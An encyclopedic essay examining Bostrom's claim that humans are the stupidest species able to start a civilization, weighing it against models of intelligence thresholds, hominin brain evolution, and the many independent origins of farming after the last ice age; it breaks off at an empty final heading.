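# The claim that humans are the least intelligent species capable of building civilization

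## What the claim says and who has made it

The best-known wording of the claim that humans are the least intelligent species capable of building civilization comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about minds far more capable than human ones, he described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He added that humans fill that niche because they got to it first, not because they are especially well suited to it. Human ancestors grew more intelligent over millions of years, while farming, cities and writing all appeared within roughly the last 12,000. If a species starts to build a civilization almost as soon as it is intelligent enough, then a species living in a young civilization has only recently become intelligent enough to build one.

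The sentence appears in the book's second chapter, which reviews possible routes to superintelligence, in a section on improving biological brains that begins on page 36. According to *SRG 4* (2014), a reading guide to the book, Bostrom argues there that better nutrition and similar measures offer modest gains, while genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. That is possible only if human brains fall short of what biology allows, and the sentence gives a reason to think they do. Bostrom sees no reason to suppose that *Homo sapiens* has reached the peak of biological cognition.

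One online collection of quotations credits the line instead to Bostrom's *Science AMA series* (2014), a question-and-answer session on Reddit dated 24 September 2014. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the citation includes a page number, 53, which an online session would not have, and the hardback of *Superintelligence* (2014) had already come out on 3 July, according to the Oxford Martin School's page for the book.

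### Other versions

Bostrom had come close to the idea five years earlier, in a short essay also called *Superintelligence* (2009). He suggested that brain power is arguably the main thing limiting how fast civilization develops. The later claim adds one inference, that if brain power was the main limit, civilization should have started at about the time there was enough of it.

In September 2010 Anna Salamon published *Humans are not automatically strategic* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. She was trying to explain why people are so bad at pursuing their own goals. Her example, borrowed from another writer on the forum, was an aspiring comedian who prepares by watching years of old *Garfield* cartoons. Salamon thought the most basic reason is that humans are "only just on the cusp of general intelligence". She guessed that perhaps 5% of people can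 reason abstractly enough to see the use of simple goal-setting habits once somebody points them out, and that far fewer adopt them unprompted. The evolutionary argument came from a reader, who replied that very little evolutionary time has passed since the smartest humans became capable of general reasoning, so we should expect to be about as stupid as a species can be while some of its members are still clever enough to transform the world.

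The independent researcher Gwern Branwen used the same idea to explain why civilization is so hard to run. *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012) reports the argument that a species able to solve the problems of civilized life easily would probably have developed civilization earlier, when it was less intelligent and would have found those problems hard. Any species that develops civilization as soon as it can should therefore expect to struggle with them.

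The idea had become a saying by the time of *How Smart Are Humans?*, another LessWrong post, where a commenter quotes it as humans "are as stupid as they can be while still taking over the world", since otherwise they would have done it earlier. The commenter adds that language, rather than problem-solving ability, may have given humans their advantage over other animals, in which case humans probably have a primitive form of language for the same reason.

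These versions differ in the achievement they describe. Bostrom wrote of starting a technological civilization, and the proverb is about taking over the world. Miles Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, paraphrased the claim as one about the dumbest animals able to build a global community. Humans farmed for thousands of years before they had anything like a global community, so the wording affects when humans first qualified.

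### The argument step by step

*How intelligent are we?* (Technically Exists, 2018), a blog post, is the fullest short statement of the reasoning. Its argument has the following steps.

1. Intelligence in the human lineage rose slowly, by small steps, over millions of years.
2. Takeoff, the point at which technology and social complexity begin to grow and keep growing without further biological change, requires a minimum level of intelligence. This minimum is the threshold.
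3. Takeoff follows soon after a species reaches the threshold.
4. Once takeoff has begun, culture changes much faster than biology, so intelligence has little time to rise further.
5. Humans are therefore still near the threshold.

The slow rise matters because it rules out a single leap that might have carried our ancestors far past the threshold. Technically Exists estimates that going from rat-like brains to chimpanzee brains took about 50 million years and major structural changes, while going from there to human brains took about 5 million years and only minor ones. (Living chimpanzees are our cousins and stand in here for a common ancestor.) Bostrom also attributes the human advance to relatively minor changes in brain size and organization, though "minor" understates a rough tripling in volume. He calls the advance swift, which it was by the standards of evolution, but 5 million years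 is still some 400 times as long as the whole history of farming, and the argument depends only on the comparison with farming.

Bostrom illustrates the speed of culture with figures for how long humanity took to expand its productive capacity enough to keep one million more people alive at subsistence level. A few hundred thousand years ago, this took about a million years. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and in the modern world economy it takes ninety minutes. Genes cannot spread through a population nearly that fast. So if a lower level of intelligence had been enough, civilization would have arisen earlier, and its members would now be less intelligent than we are.

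Most of the disagreement concerns the premise that takeoff comes soon after a species crosses the intelligence threshold. If takeoff also requires a stable climate, plants worth farming, a large population or luck, a species might remain above the threshold for a very long time while its intelligence kept rising. By the time it built its first city, it could be well past the minimum, depending on how long it waited and how fast its intelligence rose. *How minimal is our intelligence?* makes this objection, arguing that climate and the supply of storable grain set the date of the first cities, and that people living 100,000 years ago would not have built a civilization much sooner even if they had carried every gene for intelligence found in people today.

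### What "least intelligent" can mean

Humans are the only species on Earth to have built a civilization, so among actual species they are trivially both the least and the most intelligent to have done so. The claim gets its content from a comparison with possible species, such as slightly less intelligent humans, cleverer apes, or creatures on other planets. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) is scornful of such imaginary groups with a single known member. It asks who occupied the niche for human-like intelligence one or two billion years ago, if evolution tends to fill it. This is a good objection to the view that intelligent life is common, but a weaker objection to Bostrom's claim, which concerns how intelligent the first species to build a civilization would be, not how often such species evolve. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) raises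 the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved several times among our relatives, and that only humans remain because they "pulled up the ladder" by driving the others extinct.

The version of Bostrom's claim worth testing is that humans are above the threshold by a distance that is small compared with, say, the gap between chimpanzees and people. The five steps support this loose reading. Read literally, his phrase means that humans are at the strict minimum, so a species even slightly less intelligent could never have reached takeoff. A single case cannot establish anything so exact, and the five steps do not support it either, since "soon after" does not mean "at once".

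The reply to Salamon differs again in requiring only that *some* humans be clever enough. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, remarks in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that human intelligence is better described as a probability distribution than as one point on the scale from cockroach to human. If a few people invent things and everyone else copies them, only the upper end of that distribution has to reach the threshold for building civilization, and the average person can fall short of it.

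On a bell curve, about one person in a thousand scores 3.1 standard deviations or more above the average, and about one in a million scores 4.8 or more. If a population grows from a thousand to a million, its cleverest member will tend to score more than one and a half standard deviations higher than before, without any genetic change. Population growth alone could therefore make a species capable of building civilization, and the date civilization began would then be poor evidence of when the species' brains improved.

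Bostrom describes general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract problems. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) attributes human dominance to this breadth, because most animals fit one ecological niche, whereas humans can remake almost any niche to fit themselves. Other writers define intelligence by its products. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (2023) uses "technological intelligence" for life forms in the same reference class as humans, but acknowledges that the term is ambiguous. Defining intelligence by its products is risky here, because if it means whatever enables a species to build a civilization, the existence of a threshold is true by definition and cannot be tested.

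The argument requires only a rough ordering by intelligence, not IQ scores for extinct species. Ape-like ancestors are at the bottom, early members of the genus *Homo* are higher and the first farmers are higher still, and the argument holds only if a higher place in the order makes takeoff more likely. It matters little whether memory, planning or social learning contributed most, as long as they rose more or less together. But estimating how near the threshold humans are, or how far intelligence could rise above the human level, requires a separate scale, because an ordering doesn't measure distances.

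The claim also requires the ordering of species by intelligence to be fairly smooth. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model* fits this well, since it treats animal cognition as a continuum on which species differ mostly in how far they have developed a shared set of abilities. The main hypothesis of *How Smart Are Humans?* is that humans have an inborn capacity for complex language that every other species lacks, and are otherwise only modestly more intelligent than other primates, perhaps one and a half times. This is hard to square with the claim. If the capacity for language arrived all at once, our ancestors' intelligence did not rise slowly as they approached the minimum needed for civilization, and they could have landed some way beyond it.

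### When civilization began

In this argument, civilization means a society with farming, cities, writing and accumulating technology, which appeared at different times. The dates below are approximate, and new finds regularly push some of them back. The last column is based on an age of 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*.

| Event | Years ago | Share of *Homo sapiens*' history already past |
|---|---|---|
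| Split between the human and chimpanzee lineages | 6 to 7 million | – |
| Earliest known *Homo* | 2.8 million | – |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 0% |
| First farming | 12,000 | 96% |
| First cities | 5,500 | 98% |
| First writing | 5,200 | 98% |
| Industrial Revolution | 250 | 99.9% |

Takeoff could reasonably be dated to any of the last four rows. Farming came first and made the others possible. But takeoff means growth that keeps going, and some early settlements grew without starting lasting growth. *How minimal is our intelligence?* therefore picks Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, which was a trading village 6,000 years ago and the heart of a city-state by 3000 BC. The paper describes Ur as the first known city whose culture and technology demonstrably spread, and calls earlier attempts false dawns. One commenter objects that conquerors destroy their rivals' records,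 so the first civilization anybody remembers is probably not the first that existed. The author replies that hiding a large city from archaeologists is much harder than burning its archives.

Growth rates don't settle the date of takeoff either, because growth sped up sharply twice, with farming 12,000 years ago and with industry 250 years ago. Bostrom cites estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones, which implies speedups of about 250-fold and then another 140-fold.

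Either choice makes one premise easier to defend and another harder. If the marker is industry, only about ten generations have passed since takeoff, and human intelligence can hardly have evolved in that time. But that means farmers lived for more than 11,000 years without taking off, and a defender of the claim has to explain what held them back, if not their intelligence. If the marker is farming, that delay disappears, but natural selection could have raised or lowered human intelligence over the nearly 500 generations since. Under either marker, *Homo sapiens* had existed for some 288,000 years before farming began, so "soon" in the third premise can only mean soon by the standards of evolution.

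## How far past the threshold a species would be at takeoff

A species' overshoot is how far past the threshold it is at takeoff. It depends on how fast the species' intelligence is rising and how strongly intelligence affects the chance of takeoff. The calculation below combines the two, but it is only an illustration because nobody knows the true values of most of its inputs.

### A hazard that grows with intelligence

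Let a lineage's intelligence, I, rise at a steady rate r. Let the hazard, the chance per unit of time that takeoff begins if it hasn't already, be h0 × e^(kI). Here h0 is the hazard at whatever level of intelligence counts as zero, and each extra unit of intelligence multiplies the hazard by e^k. A convenient unit is one standard deviation of ability among living people, or 15 IQ points.

To reach level I without taking off, the lineage has to get through all the hazard it meets on the way up. That hazard adds up to (h0/(kr)) × e^(kI), so the chance of reaching level I without takeoff is

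exp(−(h0/(kr)) × e^(kI))

Setting this chance to one half gives the median level of intelligence at takeoff:

(1/k) × ln(k r ln 2 / h0)

Setting this probability to three quarters and one quarter gives the two intelligence levels that enclose the middle half of outcomes. These levels are 1.57/k apart, whatever h0 and r are. The model has no sharp threshold, because even a very unintelligent species has a tiny chance of takeoff. The level by which one lineage in twenty has taken off can serve as a threshold instead. The median lineage takes off 2.60/k above that level.

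| In standard deviations of ability | Each standard deviation multiplies the hazard by 10 | Each standard deviation doubles the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the middle half of outcomes | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Median overshoot | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Drop in the median level if intelligence rises ten times more slowly | 1.0 | 3.3 |

If each additional standard deviation of intelligence multiplies the hazard of takeoff by ten, most civilizations begin within a fairly narrow band of intelligence. If it only doubles the hazard, the middle half of outcomes covers about 34 IQ points, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top 1 or 2%, and the typical species that starts a civilization is nearly four standard deviations above the threshold. "Minimum" therefore has a sharp meaning only if the hazard rises steeply with intelligence, and we cannot infer how steeply it rises from a single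 case of takeoff.

A lineage that evolves slowly spends longer at each level of intelligence, so it has more chances to take off while it is still relatively dull, which explains the last row of the table. Bostrom called the human advance swift. In this model, the faster our ancestors' brains improved, the further above the minimum we are likely to have been at takeoff.

### How fast intelligence rose

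Something other than intelligence, such as an ice-age climate, might also make takeoff impossible for T years. Intelligence keeps rising during that time, so the block can add as much as r × T to the overshoot. It usually adds less, because the species might not have taken off immediately even without the block.

Brain volume is the only long record from which to estimate r. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, skull capacity grew over about 3 million years from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with an ape-sized brain, to between 1,350 and 1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. An endpoint of 1,350 implies growth of 900 cubic centimetres, or an average of 30 per 100,000 years.

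*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) gives a standard deviation of 123.8 cubic centimetres for brain volume among living people, converted from the brain weights of 906 men and women. With that figure, r is about a quarter of a standard deviation per 100,000 years. *Sex Differences in the Adult Human Brain* reports smaller standard deviations from scans of 5,216 people, 90 cubic centimetres for women and 98 for men, which put r nearer a third. Combining the sexes widens the spread because their averages differ. Gingerich also fitted a trend to 233 fossil skulls, measuring growth in proportion to brain size, and that trend works out at about 0.4 standard deviations per 100,000 years.

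At these rates, if outside conditions blocked takeoff for 100,000 years, a species would end up at most 0.25 to 0.4 standard deviations further past the threshold. Even if takeoff had been impossible for the whole 288,000 years between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farmers, the delay would have added no more than 0.7 to 1.2 standard deviations.

But brain growth was not steady. Gingerich found that brains changed little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago. They grew in the half million years between those periods, and again in the burst that led up to farming, from 0.7 million years ago until near the end of the ice age. If nearly all the growth came in those two bursts, r during a burst was between 0.6 and 1.1 standard deviations per 100,000 years, and a block would have mattered two or three times as much as under steady growth.

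In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) compared brain size with body size in 285 fossil individuals. They concluded that relative brain size rose gradually within each species, and faster in more recent species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that the rise was gradual. It points to repeated periods with little change and argues that pressures within species would have produced a smoother rise. Both accounts are evidence against a constant growth rate r. Püschel and colleagues think the acceleration fits a feedback between brains and culture, technology or language. If so, culture was already helping to set the pace of brain evolution long before takeoff.

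The estimate of r also determines how long "soon" is. If r is a quarter of a standard deviation per 100,000 years and the hazard rises tenfold per standard deviation, a species that stopped evolving at the median takeoff level would still wait an average of 250,000 years for takeoff. A species two standard deviations less intelligent would wait 25 million years, and would very probably die out first. If the hazard only doubles per standard deviation, the two waits are about 830,000 years and 3.3 million years, so the less intelligent species is at a disadvantage but hardly incapable of building civilization.

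The comparison so far uses brain volume as a measure of ability, but it is a poor one. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 studies covering more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of only 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in IQ, and Pietschnig and colleagues thought selective reporting had somewhat inflated the correlation. If the same relationship held across species, the extra 900 cubic centimetres would correspond to about 26 IQ points, which is far too little to explain the difference between *Australopithecus* and us. Either the organization of the brain changed as well, or differences between living people are a bad guide to differences between species.

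Evidence from our small-brained relatives suggests the same. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres and still made sophisticated tools. The true r could be well above or well below a quarter of a standard deviation.

### Genes against culture

The argument also assumes that intelligence has little time to rise once takeoff has begun. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013), a report on how quickly minds could improve themselves, gives two standard formulas from population genetics that help assess this assumption. If a new genetic variant has a fitness advantage of s, its carriers leave on average 1 + s times as many offspring as other people. The variant has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s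 generations, where N is the population size. A variant with a 3% advantage therefore has a 6% chance of spreading, and in a population of 500,000 it needs 875 generations.

*Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023) estimates from the pattern of mutations in modern genomes that human generations averaged 26.9 years over that period. At that pace, 875 generations take about 23,500 years. About 430 to 450 generations have passed since farming began, so a successful variant that arose in one of the earliest farmers would by now have reached roughly half of such a population. Ur went from trading village to city-state in about 37 generations.

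New brain mechanisms take even longer to evolve. If a variant helps only people who already carry another, selection can't favour it until the other is common. A chain of three variants, each with a 3% advantage but useful only once the one before it had spread, would need about 2,600 generations, or 70,000 years. Yudkowsky uses this kind of dependence to explain why human brains still look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, even though selection on intelligence had probably become much stronger.

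Average intelligence can change faster than these figures suggest because it depends on a great many genetic variants that already exist in the population. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* models such a trait when its optimal value suddenly changes. Selection slightly changes the frequencies of many variants at once, and the average shifts long before any one variant has spread through the whole population. *When should adaptation arise from a polygenic response versus few large effect changes?* uses a related model, in which the gap between the population's average and the new optimum shrinks each generation by a fraction equal to the trait's genetic variance times the strength of selection. If that fraction were 1%, half the gap would close in 69 generations, or less than 2,000 years.

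The fossil record suggests that brain size could change just as quickly. Gingerich estimates that it typically shifted by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, more than a thousand times the long-run rate, but most of those shifts cancelled out. Slow long-run evolution therefore doesn't guarantee that intelligence has stayed the same since takeoff. Whether it has depends on how strongly and consistently selection pushed it in one direction.

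### A model in which discoveries build on each other

In a 2012 online discussion of the claim, one reader proposed a rival model in which each discovery makes the next more likely, as writing does by helping people pass on what they know. The reader compared this to tossing a biased coin, with heads standing for a discovery. The formula as posted is garbled, but this version fits the description that came with it:

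chance of heads = 1 − M/(M + C + n)

Here n is the number of discoveries so far, M is a very large constant, and C is a small number representing the species' intelligence.

With the reader's values of C = 1 and M = 100,000, the first discovery takes an average of about 100,000 tosses, the second 50,000 and the tenth 10,000. All ten together take about 293,000. A species with half the value of C needs about 427,000, so it still makes all ten discoveries but takes 46% longer. Halving C also matters less as discoveries accumulate. After 100 discoveries, it lowers the chance of the next one by only half a percent, because that chance now depends almost entirely on what the species already knows. A large population can also make up for low ability, since it makes more tosses per year.

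If this is right, we can infer little about the minimum from the date of takeoff. Doubling C at most doubles the chance of the next discovery, so even if one standard deviation of ability doubles C, the hazard is no steeper than in the right-hand column of the table. An extinct species might have been as intelligent as we are and died out before it happened to make its first few discoveries.

The model's weakness is that it predicts any species with C above zero will eventually build civilization. The reader accepted that the vast majority of species have no chance of doing so, but the formula doesn't explain why. One thing it leaves out is forgetting. Suppose that on each toss, every existing discovery has a small chance d of being lost. If d is greater than 1/M, losses eventually catch up with gains, and knowledge stops growing at about C/(dM − 1) discoveries, which is only ten when C =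 1 and dM = 1.1. If d is less than 1/M, there is no such limit.

A modest improvement in how well people learn from each other, enough to lower dM from 1.1 to 0.9, would then turn permanent stagnation into sustained growth. Yudkowsky describes similar behaviour in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each time the operators pulled a control rod out further, the neutron level rose and levelled off. Once each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes.

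If extra intelligence only helps a species make discoveries, a less intelligent species would still build civilization, but later. If it also helps the species keep what it has discovered, there can be a sharp threshold, and the chance of takeoff in a given period can rise very steeply with intelligence near that threshold.

### What an early observer can infer

Technically Exists also frames the argument in terms of observers, concluding that people who find themselves in a civilization must have roughly the minimum intelligence needed to start one.

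Part of this holds up. At the long-run rates estimated from brain volume, intelligence would have risen by only 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations since farming began, or less than one IQ point. Unless selection has been unusually strong, anyone who asks the question early in a civilization will be about as intelligent as the people who started it.

It doesn't follow that those people were near the minimum. Suppose one species takes off as soon as it reaches the threshold, while another reaches it but must wait 500,000 years for the ice to melt. Ten thousand years after takeoff, thinkers in both species could make the same argument from their slowly evolving brains and very young civilizations. In the species that waited, the conclusion could be wrong by the whole amount that intelligence rose during the wait. A civilization's youth limits how much has changed since takeoff but doesn't show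 how long takeoff was delayed.

Suppose every species that builds a civilization concludes that it is no more than one standard deviation above the threshold. In the hazard model, even without an outside block, only about 40% of them would be right if the hazard rises tenfold per standard deviation, and about 10% if it doubles.

Observers can also misjudge how likely their own history was. Yudkowsky, simplifying an analysis by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, describes a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on a hard lock as on a nearly impossible one, so it is almost impossible to tell from their times which lock was harder. Similarly, wherever observers exist, the very improbable steps that led to them should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. The few million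 years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are too short to fit that pattern, so Yudkowsky infers that evolving from ape-like to human intelligence was about as easy as it looks.

The same reasoning is much less help in judging how easy takeoff was for a species like ours. The wait from the first *Homo sapiens* to farming was shorter still, but the time available was also short if such species usually survive for only a million years or so. Even if takeoff was extremely unlikely within that time, the few species that managed it would have done so at some point during their million years, and a wait of 288,000 years would be unremarkable.

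## Farming that began in many places after the last ice age

*Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) counts at least 11 regions where people independently began domesticating plants or animals, all within the last 12,000 years or so. These similar dates are harder to reconcile with the claim than any other fact about timing. If intelligence determined when farming began, people in Syria, China, Mexico and New Guinea must all have become clever enough to farm within a few thousand years of each other, although some of these populations had been separated for tens of thousands of years.

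### Where and when people began to farm

The table gives approximate dates for the earliest good evidence of cultivation. In most regions, people came to depend on their crops much later.

| Region | Years ago | Early crops |
|---|---|---|
| Fertile Crescent (from Israel and Jordan round to western Iran) | 12,000 to 11,500 | Wheat, barley, lentils, figs |
| China | 10,000 | Rice, millet |
| Mesoamerica (Mexico and its southern neighbours) | 10,000 | Squash, then maize |
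| Andes and north-western South America | 10,000 | Squash, later potatoes and quinoa |
| New Guinea | 7,000, perhaps 10,000 | Taro, bananas, yams |
| Eastern North America | 6,000 to 5,000 | Squash, sunflower, goosefoot |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 5,000 | Sorghum, pearl millet |

Some of these dates depend on what counts as farming. In *Unravelling domestication*, Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) say that millet in northern China was evolving to suit human-made ground by 6,500 years ago, and rice in central China around 6,000 years ago. These dates are thousands of years later than those in the table because they refer to changes in the plants, and people can sow and harvest wild plants for a very long time before the plants change. Larson and colleagues say that wheat, barley and rice plants that hold their ripe grain took 2,000 to 4,000 years to replace those that scatter it.

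The evidence is also much better in some places than in others. *Future-Proofing Agriculture*, a review of crop breeding, dates figs in the Jordan Valley to about 11,300 years ago, and squash and the first maize-like plants in Mexico to between 10,000 and 9,000 years ago. In New Guinea, much of the early evidence is ditches and mounds in a swamp, with few traces of the people who dug them. The Ethiopian highlands may be another place in Africa where farming began, though *The genomics of t'ef and finger millet domestication and spread* reports rival theories that it arrived there from Egypt, Sudan or Arabia.

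Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, counted about ten origins of farming. They argued that the best-understood ones were independent because each region started with local plants, showed no sign of crops from elsewhere, and had no farming neighbours at the time. The count has risen only slightly since then, although broader lists that include every area where some crop was domesticated have about two dozen entries.

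Farming began at different times in different places. Larson and colleagues find two main periods of domestication, one from 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and another from 7,000 to 4,000. The later period began thousands of years after the ice age ended, so the change in climate can't have pushed everyone into farming at once. At most it made farming possible, and other factors determined how long each population took to start.

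### Why genetic change is an unlikely cause

People reached New Guinea around 50,000 years ago, and the ancestors of Native Americans separated from other Asian populations more than 20,000 years ago. If people had the ability to farm before these populations separated, it went unused for a long time. Otherwise it must have evolved separately in each population.

For the ability to farm to have evolved separately in each region would require a remarkable coincidence. A helpful new genetic variant can take tens of thousands of years to spread, and existing variants can shift a population's average quickly only under consistent selection. Conditions in the swamps of New Guinea, the hills of the Fertile Crescent and the valleys of Mexico would all have had to select for the same ability, at the right strength, to produce farmers within a few thousand years of each other.

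A slow worldwide rise in intelligence that made farming gradually more likely doesn't fit the numbers either. Farming began independently at least 11 times in the past 12,000 years and, as far as we know, never in the 40,000 years before. Even if one earlier origin left no trace, the rate rose about 37-fold. If each standard deviation of intelligence multiplies that rate by ten, a 37-fold increase requires a rise of about 1.6 standard deviations. At the long-run rates of increase estimated from brain volume, that would take roughly 400,000 to 600,000 years.

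A cause outside the brain, such as the end of the last ice age, is a simpler explanation for why farming began in many places than a change in the brain. The end of the ice age affected every inhabited continent and came just before the first farmers.

### The Americas as a second run

The Americas are nearly an independent repeat of the experiment. Rising seas flooded the land between Siberia and Alaska around 13,000 to 11,000 years ago, before anyone in the Americas farmed. The first farmers appeared at about the same time in the Fertile Crescent, on the far side of Asia. Some people still crossed in the Arctic, and a few Norse sailors arrived about 1,000 years ago, but neither group introduced Eurasian farming, cities or writing. The dates below combine Mexico and Peru, which developed largely separately.

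| | Fertile Crescent | Americas |
|---|---|---|
| First farming (years ago) | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| First cities (years ago) | 5,500 | 5,000 |
| First writing (years ago) | 5,200 | 2,900 to 2,500 |
| Years from farming to cities | 6,500 | 5,000 |
| Years from farming to writing | 6,800 | 7,100 to 7,500 |

The American cities in the table are those of the Peruvian coast, such as Caral. Cities took longer to appear in Mexico, where Monte Albán, one of the first, dates from about 2,500 years ago. The earlier date for writing depends on a disputed inscribed block from the Olmec culture of Mexico's Gulf coast.

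The intervals are strikingly similar given how little the two hemispheres shared, which makes it unlikely that civilization in the Fertile Crescent was a fluke. But the people of both hemispheres belonged to the same species and experienced the end of the same ice age, so the Americas repeat only the last stage of the path to civilization. The comparison can't show whether a less intelligent species would have built civilization too.

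Humans invented farming independently at least 11 times, which gives a rough estimate of how far we are above the minimum intelligence needed for it. A less intelligent species spread across the same regions for the same 12,000 years would have had an even chance of inventing farming at least once if its hazard were about one sixteenth of ours. That would put it 1.2 standard deviations below us if each standard deviation multiplies the hazard by ten, or 4 below us if each only doubles it. The estimate is crude, since farming often spread into places that might later have invented it. But a species right at the minimum would have been lucky to invent farming even once, so the number of origins counts against reading Bostrom's phrase literally.

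### How an ice age could prevent farming

Richerson and colleagues argue that farming was impossible during the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory afterwards. They say it was impossible because there was too little carbon dioxide and rain, and because the climate changed too fast.

Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that the atmosphere contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide during the last ice age, compared with about 250 at the start of the Holocene, the present warm period. Plants grow more slowly when carbon dioxide is that scarce. They also lose more water, because their leaves need more pores to take in enough carbon dioxide. Much of the world was already dry during the ice age. In two models of plant growth, the land stored 33% and 60% less carbon at the coldest point of the ice age than in the Holocene.

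The swings in climate were probably worse for anyone trying to farm. Greenland ice cores record temperature and dust in enough detail to show events lasting little more than a decade, even in ice 80,000 years old. Before the Holocene, large temperature changes often began and ended abruptly, and warm or cold spikes of only a decade or two interrupted the longer swings. The Holocene record is much flatter. Greenland is far from any early farm, but mud from the sea floor off California shows a similar pattern. Water temperature there swung by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, and by about 2°C in the Holocene.

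Farmers in a typical country still lose about 10% of the harvest to bad weather. Richerson and colleagues estimate that if ice-age weather varied as much at lower latitudes as it did in Greenland, farmers would have suffered crippling losses in most years, and disasters that now come once a century might have come once a decade. People who relied on one or two crops could not switch, as foragers could, to whichever plants did well that year.

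The argument also depends on how long people take to develop farming. In the Fertile Crescent, a fast case, the change from hunting and light gathering to settled farming villages took about 4,000 years. At that pace, modern foragers should have developed farming many times over during the 30,000 years or more they lived through the ice age. But 4,000 years is also long enough that an unstable climate could keep ruining their progress.

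A cold spell near the end of the ice age helps separate the effects of unstable climate from those of scarce carbon dioxide. From about 14,500 years ago, the Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean lived in settled villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When cold, unstable conditions returned between about 12,900 and 11,600 years ago, they went back to a more mobile life. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout this period, so its scarcity can't explain the change, and Richerson and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable weather had an effect of its own. But archaeologists disagree about these events, and some believe the cold spell pushed the Natufians to try cultivating plants for the first time.

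Competition made farming hard to avoid once it was possible. Farmers can feed more people from the same land, so their numbers grow and they push foragers out, buy their land or persuade them to start farming. Farming reached the Atlantic coast of Europe about 4,000 years after it began in the Fertile Crescent. Societies rarely went back to foraging, though farmers in southern Sweden and parts of the American West did for a time.

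Calling farming "impossible" during the ice age may be too strong. A blog post by glaurung reports an analysis of ancient plant remains, according to which human harvesting began to favour wheat that keeps its grain as early as 25,000 to 32,000 years ago, in the middle of the ice age. But harvesting wild wheat is not the same as farming it. If selection began then, it went on for well over 10,000 years without producing a domesticated crop, whereas later farmers produced one in 2,000 to 4,000 years. This fits better with a climate that hindered farming than with one that ruled out every attempt. It also suggests that people were capable of much of what farming required long before they farmed.

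### Rival explanations

The Climate Chronicles (2026), a podcast on climate history, discusses whether people learned to farm because cooling and drying made it necessary or because warmer, wetter weather made it possible. The older theory, that hardship drove people to farm, doesn't easily explain why farming didn't start earlier. Richerson and colleagues point out that the ice age had about 15 similar episodes of worsening and improving climate, none of which led to farming anywhere.

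**Population pressure.** On this account, human numbers slowly built up until people could no longer feed themselves by foraging. Richerson and colleagues tested it with the standard equation for a population that grows until it fills its environment. If z is the population as a share of the most the land can support, z0 is its starting value and r is the maximum growth rate, the time needed to reach z is

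(1/r) × ln[z(1 − z0) / (z0(1 − z))]

With growth of 1% a year, a population goes from 1% to 99% of the maximum its land can support in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people could fill the Old World in about 1,400 years. Foragers must therefore have faced population pressure repeatedly during the ice age, so it can't explain why they waited tens of thousands of years to farm. It may still have helped push them into farming once the climate allowed.

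**Seasonality.** Andrea Matranga's *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024) proposes a different climate explanation, in which stronger contrasts between the seasons led foragers to settle down so that they could store food for the lean months. Once settled, they could begin to farm. Matranga tested the idea against records of past climate, terrain and the skeletons of early farmers, and found that farming tended to begin earlier where the seasons differed more. The theory also explains why people took up farming even though they ate less on average, since stored food protected them from seasonal hunger.

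**Property rights.** Nobody has much reason to plant a field if the whole band will share the harvest, and foragers have little use for strict ownership of food that moves around. The economists Samuel Bowles and Jung-Kyoo Choi therefore argue that farming and private property had to develop together. In their simulations this was possible but unlikely, which would help explain why so few populations started farming on their own, but not why none did so before the ice age ended.

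**The loss of large animals.** The Conversation's *How the extinction of ice age mammals may have forced us* notes that farming began only after mammoths, giant ground sloths and other big game had disappeared. The timing fits the Americas, but Australia lost its largest animals more than 40,000 years ago, and its people had not taken up farming when Europeans arrived. Africa kept most of its large animals, yet people there domesticated crops.

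Gillis and colleagues doubt that any single cause can explain farming in places as different as tropical forests, deserts and high mountains. They describe a recent model of the Fertile Crescent by Gaucherel and Evin that treats plants and animals together and suggests that people there may have domesticated animals before cereals. No widely accepted theory has replaced the climate explanation, but the local details vary too much for climate alone to explain how farming began.

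Early farming may also have taken less intelligence than a deliberate invention would. People who cut wheat with sickles tend to gather the ears that haven't dropped their grain. If they sow some of that grain, the next crop will hold its grain slightly better, even if no one planned it. Larson and colleagues think much of the early change in cereals happened this way, though farmers probably chose less bitter squashes on purpose. If farming began partly by accident, its date is an even weaker guide to when people became intelligent enough to farm.

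### The 2025 exchange

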